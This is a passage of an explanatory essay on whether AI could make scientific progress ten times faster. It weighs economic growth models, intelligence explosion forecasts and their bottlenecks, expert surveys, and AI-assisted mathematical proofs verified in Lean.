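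MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, although human brains differ only modestly in size. Small improvements in a model might therefore increase research output as much as running many more copies of it.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible disadvantage raised by Neil Lawrence. People communicate slowly, so they have to compress what they know into simple abstractions. Machines that exchange information quickly may have less need to do this and may never learn to do it well. That could be a serious weakness in subjects where the goal is a short explanation. Training on human writing seems to give models many human abstractions, but it's unclear whether these are enough.

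### The equation for producing ideas

More research effort doesn't bring a proportional increase in discoveries. To convert one into the other, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from the Stanford economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.

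The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much more researchers working at the same time help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β = 0, a team of fixed size can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks each year.

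Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). For progress to be ten times faster today, L^λ has to rise tenfold, so effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/λ). For that pace to continue, L^λ then has to grow as fast as A^β. Since A is now growing ten times as fast, effort must grow ten times as fast too, at 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Over ten years, that multiplies effort by a further factor of about 29.

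| λ | Rise in effort for an immediate tenfold pace | Total rise after ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | about 290 times |
| 0.75 | about 22 times | about 620 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | about 2,900 times |

With λ = 0.75, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much effort. Their conservative scenario has ten million times as much, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress. Diminishing returns are so steep that thousands of times more effort than needed only about triples the progress. Under fairly pessimistic assumptions about duplicated work, with λ as low as 0.3 and β adjusted to fit past growth, the conservative scenario still gives slightly more than a century.

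### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Jones and the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with results in several industries and found that each researcher was achieving less and less.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For maize and soybeans, one measure of research on better seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster than before. Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold from 1970 to the mid-2010s, and the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level. For the American economy as a whole, they found research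 productivity halved roughly every 13 years.

This is strong evidence that ten times as many researchers would not make progress permanently ten times faster. Suppose research effort jumped 22-fold and then went back to growing at 4 per cent a year. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and his co-authors, progress would start at ten times its old pace but slow to three times that old pace within a decade, for a total of about 50 years of progress in those ten years.

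Falling research productivity is weaker evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose equation already includes it. If progress were ten times faster, research productivity would halve about every 16 months instead of every 13 years, but AI research effort in their conservative scenario more than doubles every six months. Genewein and colleagues describe the general problem as a race between AI's growing contribution and the growing effort each advance needs. They warn that the outcome is hard to predict early on, because a small difference in growth rates matters a great deal in the long run.

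The biggest problem is that the forecast extends far past the evidence. Worldwide research effort has grown about twentyfold since 1930, and nobody knows whether an equation that fits that rise also fits a ten-million-fold one. In a footnote prompted by the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try another equation, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. Progress then reaches about 13 times its normal pace by the end of the decade in their conservative scenario, but averages only about seven times. That amounts to about 70 years of progress rather than a century, even though the equation leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case is no longer clear on this model.

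### Weak links

Jones himself is now a leading critic of forecasts like this one. His equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but production involves many different tasks, and the ones that are hardest to automate, which he calls weak links, can hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his point that the computer on your desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the early 1970s, yet you are not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones says this is because a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one.

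Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. They ask how much total output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of costs now spent on the automated tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the gain is finite, but when σ is 1 the gain is infinite.

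Using σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise American GDP by less than 2 per cent. If AI did all the work that someone can do at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy, GDP would rise by only about 18 per cent. The result depends heavily on σ, since at 0.75 the same change would more than triple GDP.

These figures are for income, which can grow much more slowly than knowledge. If AI found new drugs ten times as often while nurses worked at the same speed, medicine would advance far more than GDP. But research has weak links too. About 70 per cent of research and development spending goes on labour. On the generous assumption that all of this labour is thinking and that AI makes it unlimited, the formula implies that research output would rise by a factor of 1.7 if σ is 0.3, 3.3 if σ is 0.5, and 37 if σ is 0.75.

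MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment, but they assume σ = 1, which means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. On that assumption, physical limits raise the amount of thinking needed about fourfold. They round this up to tenfold and conclude that a 10,000-fold rise in AI effort would be enough. If σ in research is closer to 0.3, no amount of thinking would be enough while the laboratories stay as they are. This possibility is a much bigger threat to the forecast than falling research productivity.

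Their best reply is that abundant AI would change the laboratories too. It would make experiments far more valuable, so companies would pay for more of them. People who now do other work could run experiments under AI direction, and robots could take over later. Simulations and old data could replace some experiments. The average pace could also rise even if some fields stayed slow, although a cure that needs a ten-year trial would still take at least ten years.

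Jones and Tonetti's history gives the reply some support. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. They asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". Weak links do get automated, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon they will be.

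Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If automation continues as it has across American business, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones largely to their different views on weak links.

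Even the faster simulation may be too slow. In it, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do, whereas the cost of running an AI model of fixed ability has been falling several-fold a year. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the economy's machines include lathes and lorries as well as chips. Still, Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects tasks to be automated sooner than Jones does.

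Other economic models show that progress can overcome weak links. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at tasks as they gather data, and in the long run they take over the whole economy even though the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) has a model in which growth can explode despite weak links, provided automation advances fast enough. Neither result gives a date, and a weak link that lasts twenty years would be enough to make a forecast about one decade wrong.

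### What experts expect

Some surveys have asked AI researchers about a tenfold acceleration. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents to judge the argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technology, including AI itself, until progress became more than ten times faster within five years. Most of those asked gave the argument at least about an even chance of being right (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

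Respondents were more cautious about timing. They considered a future in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. These medians have not changed since the first survey in 2016. Since no task would need human labour in this scenario, these researchers apparently expect other delays, such as building equipment or waiting for experiments.

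AI researchers have no special expertise in economic growth, and their forecasts can shift by decades within a year. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. The previous year's forecast had put that date at 2164.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how important a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 thought AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with electricity and another 35 per cent chance that it would be bigger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. The survey had no question about a tenfold speed-up, but a century of progress in a decade would probably belong in the higher category.

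The panel was more impressed by AI than when it had answered the same question nine months earlier, but it may still have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

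## The forecast that AI research will speed itself up

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario leaves out the possibility that AI will improve its own software in an accelerating loop. Other forecasters think such a loop could start within a few years. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual work. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design even better ones. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence "far behind".

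Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument relies on each machine designing the next. But Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. Suppose the second machine were 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

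### A model of the loop

To make the argument precise, forecasters apply Jones's equation for producing ideas to AI software itself. A now stands for software efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The computing power, C, stays fixed, because chip factories take years to build. If AI does all the research, then research effort is L = C × A, and the equation becomes

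dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. So progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β.

Forecasters usually describe this using the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is how many times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

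Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the supply of labour rather than an intelligence explosion. A million artificial researchers become a billion, but none gets cleverer. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

### How long until progress is ten times faster?

Take λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.5. Let software efficiency start by tripling every year, which is roughly the recent rate that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use for language models. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of about 1.1, so if A starts at 1,

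dA/dt = 1.1 A^1.25

The growth rate is 1.1 A^0.25. It is twice its starting value when A reaches 16, and ten times its starting value when A reaches 10,000. Integrating the equation gives the time that A takes to reach any level:

t = (4/1.1) × (1 − A^(−0.25))

The pace of progress therefore doubles after about 1.8 years and is tenfold after about 3.3 years.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace would increase tenfold in only about 1.5 years. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their calculation starts from Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three branches of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9.

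Their calculation gives a shorter time even though their r is lower. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. But r determines only whether progress speeds up. How quickly it speeds up depends on λ − β, which is 0.39 in their calculation and 0.25 in the example above. They also assume faster growth at the start, with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Either change alone would cut the 3.3 years to about two.

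| Assumptions | Growth in the first year at the starting rate | Rise in A needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | 3 times | 10,000 times | 3.3 years |
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r = 1.39), as in Chan and colleagues | 6.3 times | about 370 times | 1.5 years |
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.54 (r = 1.39) | 6.3 times | about 60,000 times | 2.5 years |
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.68 (r = 1.1) | 3 times | over 100 trillion times | 12 years |

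A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. With the same r but a λ of 0.75, the 1.5 years becomes about 2.5, which is still very fast.

The last row of the table matters more because if r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates, but software may reach its limits before the pace is near tenfold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold after AI takes over AI research. With an r of 1.1, most increases in that range are too small to produce a tenfold pace.

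These calculations leave out any jump when AI first becomes able to do the whole job. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that AI would need about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, the company could have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues also judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, though newer systems are probably getting close. They tentatively suggest that, if recent trends continue, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people months.

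### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

In the worked example, A becomes infinite after about 3.6 years, four months after progress reaches ten times its old pace. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He set out to find which assumptions produce the infinity, and whether a real feedback loop would satisfy them.

If the rate of progress is proportional to a fixed power of A, and that power is above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date. If instead each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, dA/dt is proportional to A log A. The growth rate then keeps rising, so A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it remains finite on every date.

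The more important assumption is that improvements feed back instantly. But an AI system has to design its successor, and someone has to train that successor before it can design the next one. Ord compares this to feedback from a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. The sound takes time to reach the microphone, so the volume climbs in steps, although they are usually too short to hear. In AI, one round of improvement can take months or years.

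If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round makes A larger by a finite amount, so A can't become infinite unless infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, as in Zeno's paradoxes. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would fit into two years, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not fit into any finite time. The size of each improvement hardly matters. If the rounds shrink fast enough, A becomes infinite even when each round adds the same amount, but otherwise it stays finite however large the improvements are.

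Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for a round could shrink towards zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI is shortening the rounds, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. His view rules out only the most extreme forecasts. He notes that if AI made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would still bring a decade of progress every year.

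### Diminishing returns

The model's forecast depends on r, which is highly uncertain. Ho and Whitfill estimated it by comparing growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. For language models, their central estimate is about 1.9, with a 90 per cent chance that it is between 1.1 and 3.2. For computer vision, it is about 1.3, with a range from 0.7 to 2.1. For reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, the range is from 0.4 to 2.7.

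They acknowledge weaknesses in these figures. A count of papers on language misses some of the research that improves language models. For example, most such models use "residual connections", a technique that came largely from work on computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and computing power at about 1.3. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just below 1. Their estimates for the same kind of AI therefore fall on both sides of 1, the dividing line between explosion and fizzle.

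Chan and colleagues add that all these estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers may have credited software with gains that depended on having more chips, in which case r would be lower in a loop without new chips. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, and counting these would make r higher. On balance, the evidence suggests that r is above 1, but not strongly enough to justify much confidence.

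### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to test it. Ho and Whitfill show that this could matter even if more thinking can always make up for a shortage of chips, a generous assumption that MacAskill and Moorhouse also make about laboratories. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research spending, thinking accounts for only a third of the gains, so r/3, rather than r, has to exceed 1. Dividing by three brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

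If thinking can't always make up for a shortage of chips, there is also a limit to how fast progress can go. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case that corresponds to a σ of about 0.83 in Jones and Tonetti's formula. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster. This speedup wouldn't last, because new ideas would get harder to find while the number of experiments stayed the same. With β = 0.5 and software efficiency tripling every year at the start, the pace would fall from 30 to 10 times the normal rate in about six weeks, and return to normal in under two years. By then AI would have made about six years' worth of software progress.

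How much AI can speed up its own research depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have studied the little data available. According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's results suggest that an explosion in AI progress from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough, researchers could do far more with the chips they have.

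There is evidence for both. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help the largest models most also take the most computing power to find and check. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and artificial researchers might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter with experiments, such as giving researchers random computing budgets and seeing how much they discover. However, only a few companies have enough chips to test whether an idea works at the largest scale.

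### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model assumes that AI can do all of AI research. It also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If researchers were interchangeable, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

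Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI must become able to do more of these tasks, because otherwise the remaining human work limits the pace of research. It must also become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because otherwise the same chips are spread over more work. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and an explosion happens only if both values exceed 1.

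Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes a particular split of research work between short and long tasks, under which each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. After removing the part of this progress that came from more computing power, the return for automation is 3.45, far above the threshold, compared with only 1.07 for efficiency.

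All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns exceeded 1, and in 80 per cent, efficiency had the lower return. So tasks that only people can do may be less of an obstacle than the slow growth of efficiency.

The 49 per cent includes draws in which the returns are barely above 1 and progress would accelerate very slowly, so, as Tadepalli warns, it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. METR's tasks may not represent research well either. Ord argues that an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. If choosing a promising research question is a different skill from completing a long programming job, the time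 horizon could keep doubling while people still had to choose the questions.

### Long training runs

Training one of the largest models can take three months or more. If each round of improvement required a new three-month run, only four rounds would fit in a year. To make ten years of progress in that year, software efficiency would have to rise about 59,000-fold, so each new model would need to be about 16 times as efficient as the last. At today's pace, efficiency improves by about a third in three months.

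Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could also progressively shorten training runs and experiments. A more efficient method lets a company train the same model in less time or a better model in the same time, but the company can't get the full benefit of both.

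Ord notes that some improvements take only seconds to try, such as changes to the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. These changes affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so he expects the gains from them to run out quickly unless the model improves too. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit progress. AI companies know how long their own rounds of improvement take, and Ord suggests requiring them to report it.

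### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often slows down. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

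Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that chips are approaching physical limits. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

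Thorstad finds few opposing arguments strong enough to outweigh these doubts. One comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who differed only modestly from an average person yet designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

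That reply is fair, but the model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas as β, so that point is weaker than it looks. Moore's law shows how progress could accelerate anyway. Chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so roughly four doublings of effort produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up enormously despite the diminishing returns.

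The contrast between exponential computing power and linear performance depends partly on the choice of scale. As Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. If a player's rating rises linearly, by the same number of points each year, the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody knows which scale better reflects usefulness in research, so Ord's point weakens Thorstad's objection but doesn't support his opponents' view.

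Thorstad's case is much stronger against machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice than against a few years of very fast progress. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that a rapid change in what AI can do is credible. A tenfold pace requires AI research to get past its bottlenecks, but it doesn't require machines that far beyond people. Thorstad's doubts about getting past the bottlenecks agree with the evidence about computing power for experiments.

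### What AI researchers think

AI researchers are divided too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

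Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk seeming like crackpots. Both groups' views may be biased, since academics face this pressure, companies need to impress investors, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies.

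Fifteen of those interviewed distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, rather than producing them. One doctoral student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to do this, and that most ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously. AI has since come to write most of the code at leading AI companies, but no one has shown that it has made as much progress in choosing ideas as in carrying them out.

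The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations, and others were included because they had published on self-improving AI.

### What faster AI progress would mean for other sciences

Suppose the loop works and AI progress becomes ten times faster. In the calculations above, software efficiency rises between about 370-fold and 60,000-fold by the time progress reaches that speed, except when r is only 1.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade would take about 600 times today's research effort. If AI were already doing as much research as people when the loop began, it could supply that much effort within a few years.

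AI that speeds up its own research might not improve equally in every subject. AI improves most easily where it can make many attempts and quickly learn which worked. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can test changes to AI software rapidly, while progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI excel at work where no clear procedure can rate the results. A loop that made AI vastly better at programming might therefore make it only somewhat better at judging a theory of ageing.

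Even AI that surpassed people at everything would need laboratories, materials and permission to run trials. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they accept that these needs might keep such AI from speeding up technology much.

Software improvements alone could also achieve only so much. Forethought's assumed limit on efficiency gains is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. If that is right, an explosion would give scientists the AI of the 2030s or early 2040s a good deal sooner. Cancer researchers would still have to wait for clinical trials, but mathematicians would not. Chan and colleagues think AI could far surpass people in mathematics long before it does so in general.

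## Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematicians can test an idea without waiting for a clinical trial or a telescope, because a computer can check any proof written in Lean. In the second half of 2026, AI systems helped settle several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

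### Guessing and checking inside a computer

The systems work in roughly the same way. A language model trained on much of the mathematical literature writes many attempts at a proof. The model, or another copy of it, looks for gaps in each attempt, drops the hopeless ones and tries to repair the rest. Once an argument seems complete, the model translates it into Lean. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and shows where it failed, and the model tries again.

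Human proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean allows no gaps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you have to define "even", write the numbers as 2a and 2b, and show from the rules of arithmetic that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A small program called the kernel then checks each inference. People can build on Mathlib, a shared library that holds a large body of mathematics already proved in Lean.

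When a computer can check the answer, both halves of Popper's cycle, guessing and refuting, become fast. Thousands of copies of a model can guess at once, and the checker can reject bad guesses without anyone reading them. Developers can also train models on the checker's results, which gives the models a very large supply of reliably marked practice problems.

Checking long proofs used to be very slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack oranges. Referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014.

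AI also speeds up criticism of proofs that nobody has formalised. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft on the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it online. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

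However, a proof checker verifies only the formal proof. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that one of OpenAI's Lean proofs did not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem can still be true, but readers of the written version may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

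ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This function has a standard extension to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann guessed that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a simple formula gets within about 38,000 of that count. If Riemann was right, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

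On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. The dated record of the work covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, but Alpöge had been doing mathematics with Claude for months before that and had hoped to attack this problem since he was a student.

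*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. The proof sets a limit on how far a weighted count of primes can stray in one direction. This is the hard part.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the count stray past that limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2. A zero on the left would need a partner on the right, so there are none on the left either.

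The first step uses a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift strengthens the limit by about the same amount, but the errors grow with the square of the chain's length. When counting primes up to x, about √x lifts give the best balance, and this produces the square root that the hypothesis requires.

Alpöge chose the problem and the opening strategy. He started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar question about polynomials over finite number systems. Stepanov's argument relies on how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a full-scale version. After that, by his account, Claude far outpaced him. Claude suggested the chain of √x lifts, and parts of the proof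 use mathematics that Alpöge says he has not mastered.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code because a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it inappropriate to publish something so unreadable. The code had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. It was seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one file contained any comments, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

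Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to ask about any AI proof in Lean: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not an easier one, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day.

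The first question was easy to answer because people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added it to Mathlib. For the second, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. For the third, two independent tools found that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched Mathlib's statement.

For the last question, volunteers ran the proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. A faulty proof would pass them all only if every checker had a bug that let it through. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

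These checks were quick for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took 28 minutes on a large computer and another took just over three minutes. Few human proofs are ever checked this thoroughly, let alone on the day they appear.

Volunteers then tried to shorten the proof. They found that only 6.6 per cent of it was the final argument, while the rest built the tools that argument needed, including whole theories that nobody had put into Lean before. Deleting unused code shortened the proof by at most 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

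Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite they had produced with Claude. It had about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core computer can compile it in one to two hours, while the first version took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. A day later, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the rewrite proved exactly the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

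### Who found the strategy?

A human expert and an AI model both contributed ideas to the Riemann proof. In other results of 2026, AI's role ranged from carrying out a human plan to finding the whole argument.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians have wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. The question has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove that blowup can happen in the simpler Euler equations, which ignore friction, if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. A day later OpenAI announced the same result for Navier–Stokes.

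Two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had invented the strategy behind both proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the strategy repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The larger motion amplifies each set of ripples exponentially, so that it dominates the flow by the time the next set is added.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for its 166-page solution. Buckmaster disputes the company's account of how it reached the result, and Aaronson says OpenAI swooped in with far greater resources after hearing that others were making progress.

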